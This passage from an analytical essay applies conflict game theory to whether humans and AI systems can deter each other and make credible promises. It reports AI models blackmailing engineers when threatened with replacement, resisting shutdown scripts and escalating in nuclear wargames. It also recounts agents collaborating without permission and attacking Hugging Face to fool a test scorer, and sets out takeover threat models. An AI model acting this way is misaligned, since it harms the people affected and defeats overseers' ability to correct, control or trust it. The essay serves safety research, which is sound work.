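- The AI might shut itself down destructively, in the extreme case by blowing up the world.
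- It might first build other AIs to make sure it stayed off, or spend a long time rearranging the world so that its plan could not fail.
- It might come to care about something else, such as its own survival or helping similar AIs to shut down.
- Training is imperfect. An AI with a strong habit of finishing every task might put off its shutdown until it had finished its other work.
- People might depend on the AI for years before it found a way to the button.
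- A company whose AI kept shutting itself down might simply make the button harder to reach, and go on doing so until the AI was dangerous.

Conitzer also sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, mainly to show how many assumptions such a proof needs. Developers must foresee every dangerous ability, AI must not improve in large jumps, the AI must press the button as soon as it can, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. The last condition depends on the developers' restraint, which no choice of goals for the AI can guarantee. He recommends the method only as an addition to other safety measures.

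### An AI too strong to need people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think promises would be worthless with an AI far more capable than people, well into what Salib and Goldstein call the high level of power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that such an AI would wipe out humanity while pursuing its goals.

MIRI's *The Problem*, an online statement of the same case, gives two main motives. An AI with almost any goal could use more matter and energy, including the air, water and sunlight that people need to live. It would also have a reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence with different goals, which could be a serious competitor.

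Even a country that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI argues that this would not protect people from an AI that could gain more by taking what they have. People stopped giving most horses food and shelter in exchange for work once they had cars. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and argues that Arnault would still not pay $77 for a biscuit he could buy more cheaply elsewhere.

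But if people need so little, even a slight preference for keeping them alive might be enough to save them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Human societies spend a larger share than that on many things they care little about. Soares had already claimed in the post that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He replied to Christiano that he had not thought much about the question, but considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He added that such an AI might replace people with an altered version that suited it better.

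Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AIs, in which each might seize resources from people to avoid losing. Weaker AIs might also kill people because they had no other way to make sure people weren't a threat. In both cases, the AI would be acting partly out of fear.

Fear also has a place in Yudkowsky and Soares's account. The AI wants to disable the off-switch because people could use it, and to prevent a second superintelligence because people could build one. This creates a commitment problem, because people can't credibly promise never to build another AI when governments change and a company in another country might ignore the promise. If people could verifiably give up the ability, the AI would have less to fear from them, though it might still want their resources.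 Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them closely enough. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI would need almost no effort or resources to protect itself from people.

All of this supposes that one AI pulls far ahead. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, most researchers who worry about an AI takeover are much less convinced that a single system will rapidly become able to defeat humanity. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario Asterisk considers fairly extreme, forecasts several competing AIs growing stronger over years. Lawfare likewise says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would win. If these critics are right, people may spend years facing AIs that are strong enough to fight but not sure of winning, and such AIs have the most reason to fear shutdown.

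### Deals without a balance of power

An AI in that middle range might agree to a deal, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect that an AI bent on preserving itself would probably keep the deal only until it could take over. Deals between people tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Mutual assured destruction also depends on this, and would fail if one country found a reliable way to destroy the other. Bengio and colleagues compare advanced AI to an invasive species. A predator needs some of its prey to survive, but companies are designing AI to do the work people do now, so AI might eventually not need people.

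Fearon's example of two parties dividing $100 shows how little a one-sided deal might offer people. If the AI is certain to win and a war would cost it $1, it will accept no less than $99. Both sides still prefer a deal to war, but people get at most $1. If war would cost the AI only one cent, people get at most one cent.

If people expect their share to shrink like this as the AI grows stronger, they have the same reason as a declining state to attack while they can still win. That could tempt them to strike first even if the AI never became afraid.

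Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody should build superintelligent agents without first finding a way to make them safe by design. They propose an alternative, Scientist AI, which developers would train to explain and predict events but not to pursue goals. A system with no goals would have no reason to resist shutdown. They acknowledge that someone could still turn it into an agent by asking it how to achieve something, acting on the answer, and feeding it the results.

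### Other ways an AI differs from a state

An AI can copy itself, and a hidden copy could work much like a missile submarine. If the AI knew that a copy would survive a shutdown, it could wait instead of striking first. But people would then lose their power to stop the AI, so they might attack as soon as they suspected it was making copies. The danger to peace would be greatest while the copying was under way, as it is while a state is still building a nuclear weapon. Copies also make AIs stronger. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in numbers and resources.

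People can inspect an AI far more closely than one state can inspect another. Developers can examine its internal workings and test it in thousands of invented situations before they release it. This ought to reduce the fear of a first strike, because people can look for evidence of the AI's goals. But they can't yet interpret much of what they find, and MIRI warns that training an AI not to have suspicious thoughts may only teach it to hide them.

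The AI can't inspect people in the same way, and it may know that they stage tests. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could pretend to be about to replace an AI to see whether it tries to escape, though they urge great care. An AI that expects such tests may be slower to attack, since any opportunity could be a test. It also has good reason to doubt a sincere promise to leave it alone.

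Nuclear states know roughly what retaliation would do to them, because they have tested their weapons and seen what two early bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody has comparable evidence about a war between people and AI, because neither side has a tested means of retaliation. The AI can't be sure what its surviving copies could do after a human attack, and people can't be sure they could still shut down the data centres after an AI attack. This uncertainty probably weakens deterrence, though neither side could rehearse a first strike either.

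A government controls a state's bombers, but a company usually controls an AI's off-switch and may shut the AI down for ordinary business reasons, such as a cheaper replacement. Bengio and colleagues think that an AI determined to preserve itself might then rush to attack, even if it wasn't sure its plan would work. The company also can't promise what its competitors or its government will do. These differences make a first strike more likely. But a government could pass a law requiring the company to keep its promises to an AI, while no higher authority can make a great power keep its promises.

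### Partial control over goals

Developers can remove the AI's reason to strike only if they can set its goals, and MIRI is very pessimistic about that. It compares training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served them well until they invented junk food. An AI might likewise behave well in training because of a goal that leads it to act very differently once it has more power.

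Getting AIs' goals right most of the time could still help. In the assurance game from the previous section, people do best to hold back unless they think the AI is more than one-third likely to attack. Suppose developers get the goals right nine times out of ten. Even if every misaligned AI would attack, people face only a 10% risk, so they hold back. A misaligned AI that mainly wants to survive can work this out, so it has less reason to attack out of fear.

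The one-third threshold falls if people have more to lose. It assumes that people get 0 if the AI attacks while they hold back. If they count that outcome as −10,000, because it could mean extinction, and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold is about 4%. Developers who succeed nine times out of ten would have made AI much safer, but the 10% failure rate would still be enough to make people attack. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, as in the example of the two bomber fleets.

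Changing an AI's goals is also one of the human attacks it may fear. MIRI argues that an AI pursuing one goal would treat an attempt to give it another as an obstacle, as it would shutdown. Developers can therefore correct its goals safely only while it is too weak to resist or doesn't object. Otherwise, trying to retrain the AI to remove its reason to attack could provoke an attack.

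## What AI systems do under threat in experiments

Researchers can stage a threat to an AI to test whether it makes the AI more dangerous. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. It grew out of a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which Willison describes in a blog post about the study, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic let the model read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

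Anthropic then tested 16 models. When faced with both a conflict of goals and the threat of replacement, leading models from the major companies used blackmail 65% to 96% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*. In the most extreme scenario, a model could cause a man's death, and DeepSeek-R1 chose to do so 94% of the time, according to LawAI's legal commentary on the study. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted being replaced.

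### Threats and conflicting goals

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, wrote that the models resorted to blackmail when their "goals or existence" were threatened. These two causes correspond roughly to greed and fear in the games between states. A believable promise not to replace the models would be enough to make them safe if only the threat of replacement made them dangerous, but it would achieve little if the cause was a conflict of goals.

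Anthropic's researchers tested two factors separately: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between the model's goals and the company's. One of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, reported that either one was enough to produce harmful behaviour without the other. The blogger thezvi quotes his account in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. LawAI argues that the threat of replacement best explains what the models did, but on Lynch's account it can be only part of the explanation, because some models would have acted against the company even if nobody had planned to replace them.

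The blackmail is harder to explain when the model was threatened with replacement but its goals didn't conflict with its developers'. An AI that resists shutdown only to achieve its goal should not object if its developers share that goal, because the new system would presumably pursue it too, perhaps more effectively. A model that resorts to blackmail anyway may put some value on its own survival, or it may be acting out what AIs in stories do when someone tries to switch them off. The blackmail would be just as harmful in the second case, but the behaviour would depend on how closely a situation resembled the stories.

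The researchers said that all the models reasoned deliberately and showed that they knew the acts were unethical. But Lynch also said he had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude before he tried the same prompts on other companies' models. The 96% blackmail rate therefore comes from a situation he had searched for, and the rate in ordinary office work would be far lower. The prompts also worked on other companies' models, which is better evidence than the 96% because it means the behaviour was not a quirk of how Anthropic trained Claude.

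The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. Under one threat, the rates ranged from 94% for DeepSeek-R1 to zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which supports the view that how developers train a model matters at least as much as the threat it faces.

### Whether models accept being switched off

A simpler test is whether a model lets someone switch it off in the middle of a task. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next question would run a script that shut them down. Some models still managed to answer later questions, which the researchers counted as resisting.

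One objection is that the models had unclear instructions. A model told to work through a set of questions might treat the shutdown script as a fault blocking the job. If so, a clear order to accept shutdown should end the resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that when the user's prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of avoidance fell to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4.

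Unclear instructions could therefore explain nearly all the resistance from the two OpenAI models, but they explain Grok 4's poorly. That model may have given the original task more weight than the later request, which would still be a problem for anyone trying to switch it off. The review adds that most of the results for the remaining twelve models might well be evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

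In Saklakov's formula, an AI decides whether to resist by weighing the risk of shutdown against the cost of a takeover. Adding one instruction to the prompt changes neither, yet it changed how GPT-5 and o3 behaved, so they probably weren't making that calculation. Developers may be able to prevent much of the resistance from some AI systems by asking them to accept shutdown, whereas no state could disarm a rival by asking it to accept an attack.

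The review examines whether such results support the much stronger claim that, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A model that keeps answering questions is doing something far less extreme. It has little to gain by staying on, and it may not be capable of the long-term planning that made the AI in the formal models dangerous.

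### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They also announced their intentions, and were free to lie.

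At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games and threatened to destroy cities in 76%. Each model played 14 games, including one against a copy of itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

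The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more willing to escalate than it was. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks happened this way. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

That choice is the closest any of the games came to a deliberate first strike out of fear. It came on the fourth turn of a scenario in which Gemini was told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A player who believed this should strike, by the same arithmetic as in the example of the two bomber fleets. Gemini wrote that "the window for preemptive action is closing". But by its own account its opponent was already using nuclear weapons, so Gemini was trying to launch the first all-out strike in a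 nuclear war that had already begun.

A frightening prompt was not enough to make every model strike. Claude was more sceptical in the same scenario. It pointed out significant gaps in its intelligence about the enemy, and said that acting on that intelligence might start the nuclear war it was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Three turns later, it wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. It later escalated and won the game.

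GPT-5.2 seems to have responded more to the prospect of losing than to fear of attack. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon because the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". This is closer to a declining power's reasoning than to fear of a surprise attack. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of other features of the scenarios.

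The models seldom backed down when threatened. They made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and their opponents de-escalated on the next turn only 27% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. These results suggest that such systems may be hard to deter, but they don't prove that threats made the models more aggressive. An experimenter would have to compare how the models act with and without a threat to show that, as the two-button laboratory game did with people.

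### What the nuclear games can show

The rules of Payne's game gave the models a reason to escalate even if they weren't afraid. A player gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its rival, and a large enough lead won the game. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the game rewarded aggression and that its accidents forced some escalation, yet the models still almost always stopped short of attacking population centres. An essay in War on the Rocks describes Payne's study as more careful about its caveats than most of the headlines about it.

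League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result from their own wargame. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. In the first, the two sides avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons. Under the spiral model, this should have frightened Blue and made war more likely, but the two sides avoided war again, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

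On this evidence, giving a player an ambitious goal did more to cause escalation than giving its rival something to fear. League and Dawson say their results can't settle the matter because they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, which may be why the first two versions stayed peaceful. Others attribute escalation to the text that models learn from, which contains far more about threatening an enemy than about backing down. League and Dawson propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals separately from the way players choose moves.

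They also found that models sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on a lot of text about the Cold War might likewise make nuclear threats because that is what leaders in a nuclear crisis discuss. Running the same model a thousand times would not reveal this, since every copy would have the same habit.

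AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) raises the more basic objection that no government is likely to let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders don't want to give up that decision, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to make it. Payne doesn't expect governments to delegate the decision either, though he does expect AI to advise them. The objection is a good reason not to treat the 95% as a forecast of nuclear war, but it matters less for how AI systems reason when a prompt tells them an attack is coming. On that question, the games only show how the models reason while playing a role, since nobody threatened to shut down the models themselves.

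### An attack without a threat of shutdown

In July 2026 AI agents did serious harm outside any simulation. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve hidden data as proof. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to cooperate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators study what the agents did and why. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

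Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, so they didn't need to steal them. But they believed the automated scorer would also check whether they had got the answers in the intended way, and they wanted to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. Many of them had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

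Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists some less common reasons for joining the attack, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining login details that other agents could use. Fear of being shut down is not on the list. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes agents that volunteered for experiments on the scorer and ended their own runs early so that the others could learn from the result. An AI that cared above all about staying switched on would not have done this. It makes sense for an agent that values survival only as a means to beating the test, because hundreds of others were still working on the same problem. This behavior is the opposite of the blackmail by models whose goals didn't conflict with their developers'.

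The agents did respond to one kind of threat. They expected the scorer to check for cheating and fail them, so they attacked the check instead of giving up cheating. The threat was only to their scores, and as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put the check in place. Even so, the agents did what Salib and Goldstein expect an AI to do with an off-switch, which is to target a safeguard it thinks it can disable.

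The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. It comes largely from the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, in about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI systems, which they say are often unreliable. They also concentrated on a single week, although agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. In Cotra's personal view, the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover, and the agents could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

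If the investigators are right about the motive, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score, so a promise not to shut them down would not have protected the company. To remove their reason to attack, OpenAI would have had to change the test or the agents' goals.

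## Whether humans and AI systems can make promises that hold

The power to shut an AI down can deter it only if the AI also expects to be safe if it holds back. People would have to promise it that safety, and it would have to believe them. A state that wants to reassure a rival can take steps that an aggressor would be unwilling to take, let in inspectors, or build a track record over years of dealings. Humans and AI systems have no established equivalents, although a lawyer, a philosopher and at least one AI company have started to suggest or try some.

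### Costly signals

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when a state can prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

Pulling tanks back from a border could show a rival that a state is peaceful. Suppose better relations are worth 3 to any state. A peaceful state that loses 2 in protection by withdrawing its tanks will withdraw them. A state that needs the tanks for an invasion might lose 6, so it would keep them, and its rival can tell which kind of state it faces. Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe did more to convince American leaders than Mikhail Gorbachev's talk of cooperation.

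Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and, in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, report strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. But signals can make people more cooperative and still leave many of them hostile. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that a state can also reassure others just by consistently saying in public that its aims are cooperative. This should work best where a hostile state would lose something by hiding its plans.

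A misaligned AI might give up very little by hiding its plans, because behaving well is its best strategy while it is weak. Good behaviour in ordinary work is therefore poor evidence of its intentions. Reporting a flaw in the security around it would be more informative, because an AI that was planning to escape would lose a route out, while one with no wish to escape would lose nothing. However, an AI that had found several flaws could report one and keep the rest secret.

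### A right not to be deleted

The simplest promise people could make to an AI is not to delete it. Salib and Goldstein model a set of basic rights under which people may not permanently switch an AI off or change its goals without its consent. The company that owns the AI can still make it work for the company all the time.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
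| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

In the starting game, an AI that held back while humans attacked got 0 and humans got 5,000. The new rights move 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI now gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans get more by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone. So humans exploit, the AI obeys, and neither side gains by changing its choice.

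Oddly, if people became kinder and left the AI alone, this peace would give it a reason to attack them, because it would get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by not attacking.

It is also fragile, because it requires the two sides to have more than 4,000 to divide. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will fight, and humans must get more than 3,000 or they have no reason to exploit it. If a one-sided attack left the winner with 3,999 instead of 5,000, the starting game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no set of basic rights could satisfy both sides.

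Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would believe the promise. Humans lose whatever the AI gains from these rights, so they always have a motive to take it back. If a later law cut the AI's share from 1,500 to 900, the AI would do better to fight, and an AI that expected such a law might fight now.

### Storing retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model, and of any it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave safety as one of its reasons, since some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record the model's preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them.

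Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under these rules, in January 2026. The company kept Opus 3 available to paying users. The model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings", so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, although its *Model deprecations*, a page for software developers, says the company hopes to make past models public again at some point.

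In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. The Decoder reported that critics found it increasingly hard to tell philosophical caution from marketing.

Anthropic calls the promise small and low-cost, which makes it a weak signal in Kydd's sense, because a company that meant to exploit its models could also afford to store their weights. The promise also does little for an AI that wants to achieve something, because a model in storage achieves nothing. In Salib and Goldstein's game, the AI obeys only if obeying is worth more than 1,000 to it. If revival would be worth 3,000 and storage 0, it will obey only if it thinks its chance of revival is above one in three. The promise might do more to reassure an AI that objects to being erased.

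To persuade the first kind of AI, Anthropic would have to say when it would switch old models back on. It would also have to show that the promise could still be kept after a bankruptcy or a change of owner, perhaps by giving an independent trustee copies of the weights and the money to run them.

### Making peace worth more than victory

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract is little use to an AI if the AI's owner can seize the proceeds, or if anyone can threaten to destroy the AI during the bargaining. Their example is the Portuguese Inquisition, which used its power of arrest to take the wealth of Jewish merchants. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to people the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with Portugal.

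Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as giving an AI computing time in return for a new vaccine.

In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 3 if a sale is completed and 1 if they don't trade. Without contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, so neither side risks a deal. If a court can make the cheat pay, cheating is worth only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

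A trade earns each side only 3, but one trade can lead to another, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. That is more than the 5,000 a side would gain from victory, which would end the trading.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This is an assurance game. The more the AI expects to gain from trade, the more likely it must think a human attack is before it attacks. If it expects long-run trade to bring it 6,000, it attacks when it puts the chance of a human attack above 1/2. If it expects 10,000, the threshold rises to 5/6.

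Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still force a weak AI to work only for them. Granting the rights then would be a costly signal because people would be giving up that power.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in those cases, neither side could expect to stop needing the other within a few years.

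### How long the trading has to last

The figure of 1,667 trades is right only if a distant gain is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally mean more trades were needed. But with their numbers, it can mean that no number of trades is enough. If each trade carries a 0.1% risk of ending the relationship, all future trade is worth only 3,000 on average. It is worth more than 5,000 only if the risk is below 0.06% per trade. An AI that traded once a day would therefore have to believe that the chance of humans cancelling its rights was less than about 20% a year. For an AI that traded once a week, the chance would have to be less than about 3% a year.

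An AI might also trade for years and then attack. In the model, an attack replaces everything a side has earned so far with a flat 5,000, which makes a late attack look pointless. That rule would be reasonable if war destroyed whatever trade had built, but an AI that had already used its computing time to get the results it wanted would keep those results. It would then compare 5,000 with the value of the trade still to come, and attack once it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade between humans and AIs need not have a foreseeable end.

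Whether promises between humans and AI systems hold depends on people continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI may eventually do every job better than humans, but they argue that it might still hire them. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. She instead pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour. An AI that wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its scarce chips to find primes.

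The argument works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for energy and does better by taking theirs. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might solve its energy problem, for example by helping to build fusion reactors. This is possible, but people would still be relying on the AI being short of something they don't need.

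An AI that depends on people from the start has another reason to keep the peace. If its data centres would soon fail without human repairs, victory might be worth 2,000 to it instead of 5,000. Peace, at 3,000, would then be its first choice even without a long future of trade, and it would attack only if it thought a human attack more likely than not. This protection would disappear once robots could do the repairs. Anthropic estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings. It also estimates that they compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of them, but an AI that needed robots to survive might not care much about the cost.

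### Whether property would make AI more dangerous

An AI that can own things could use its wealth to buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI strong enough to threaten people would attack at once if it had no rights, so in the worst case rights only delay the fight. They concede that a delayed fight could be worse if the AI had grown too strong to lose by then.

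Their reply depends on a fight being nearly certain if the AI has no rights. Suppose people would win a fight today 60% of the time. Suppose also that granting rights creates a 20% chance that the AI becomes unbeatable and then attacks, and otherwise leads to peace. If a fight is certain without rights, granting them cuts the risk of defeat from 40% to 20%. But if a fight is only 30% likely without them, granting them raises the risk of defeat from 12% to 20%.

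To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. They would bar an AI from improving its own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. It would have to keep records of how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights, as a form of inspection. It would have no general right to privacy or to copy itself freely. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might do no immediate harm. These penalties could deter an AI with property because it has something to lose, whereas threats could not deter an AI that already expects deletion.

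People could also keep the ability to make an AI worse off if it attacks. Salib and Goldstein suggest a shutdown system that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. They argue that losing those chips would hurt the AI far more than it would hurt people. Either system would have to be out of the AI's reach, or it would become the AI's first target.

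### Whether humans would keep their word

Humans could still revoke the rights. Salib and Goldstein think humans would have little reason to, because they would lose the gains from trade. Foreign companies and immigrants in the United States can't vote in many elections, but courts enforce their contracts, and the government doesn't tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless.

The company that owns an AI, however, has a different interest from everyone else. If the AI has no rights, the company can keep everything it produces. Giving the AI rights would make the public safer but cost the company part of its income, so AI companies might lobby to weaken the law.

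Some critics fear that society could never take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein also reply that if AIs did something terrible, people would unite against them and the rights would probably not stand in the way. This should reassure people more than AIs. It makes the promise less believable, because a peaceful AI could lose its rights over what a different AI had done and would have no way to prevent this.

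An AI would therefore learn less from the text of a law than from a case in which a court ordered a powerful company to pay an AI what it owed, and the company paid.

### Paying an AI to reveal its goals

AI safety researchers have also proposed a much smaller bargain that would not require giving AI systems full legal rights. A company would offer an AI a reward, such as computing time or a donation to a cause the AI favoured, for revealing that it had goals its makers did not intend.

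An AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of a takeover worth 5,000 to it should value hiding its goals at 1,000. If it reveals them and the company doesn't pay, it expects to be retrained, which is worth 0 to it. It should therefore accept an offer of 1,500 only if it is more than two-thirds sure of being paid. For a weaker AI with a 2% chance of takeover, hiding is worth only 100, so it should accept the same offer if it puts the chance of payment above about 7%. These deals are therefore cheapest while the AI is weak, which is also when developers have the most time to act on what they learn.

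At present an AI has little reason to expect payment. Salib and Goldstein point out that its contracts are unenforceable, and that its owner can break promises to it or take whatever it earns. A credible offer would need published terms and an outsider who held the reward in advance. The company would also need a record of paying for earlier disclosures, including embarrassing ones. Anthropic has acted on some small requests from its models. When Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for standard retirement interviews and more support for users attached to old models, the company introduced both. Neither change demanded much of the company, so they don't show what a company would do if a disclosure meant withdrawing a profitable product.

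An AI with harmless goals could also falsely claim to have bad ones to get a reward, so the company should grant the reward only for claims it can check, such as a report of a hidden behaviour that its engineers can reproduce.

### Honest offers and staged tests

Even a company that intended to pay would have to convince the AI that the offer was not another test, like the invented emails in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with its retirement interviews, in which a model's answers can depend on whether it thinks the conversation is real and whether it trusts the company.

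If the AI thinks only one such offer in ten is real, an offer of 1,500 is worth 150 to it. That is still enough for the weak AI in the last example, which gives up 100, but far too little for the stronger one, which gives up 1,000. To persuade the stronger AI, the company would have to offer more than 10,000, twice what the AI expects from a successful takeover.

Developers can't easily stop deceiving AIs in tests, because an AI that recognises a test may show only how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching. But a developer could reserve one kind of message for true statements and never use it in a test. It could announce this rule publicly so that later models would learn about it in training. The developer would have to keep the rule even when it suspected a model of hiding something serious and a lie might expose it, because a single known exception would give every later model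 a reason to doubt these messages. The messages would also have to be hard to forge, or any user could make promises in the developer's name.
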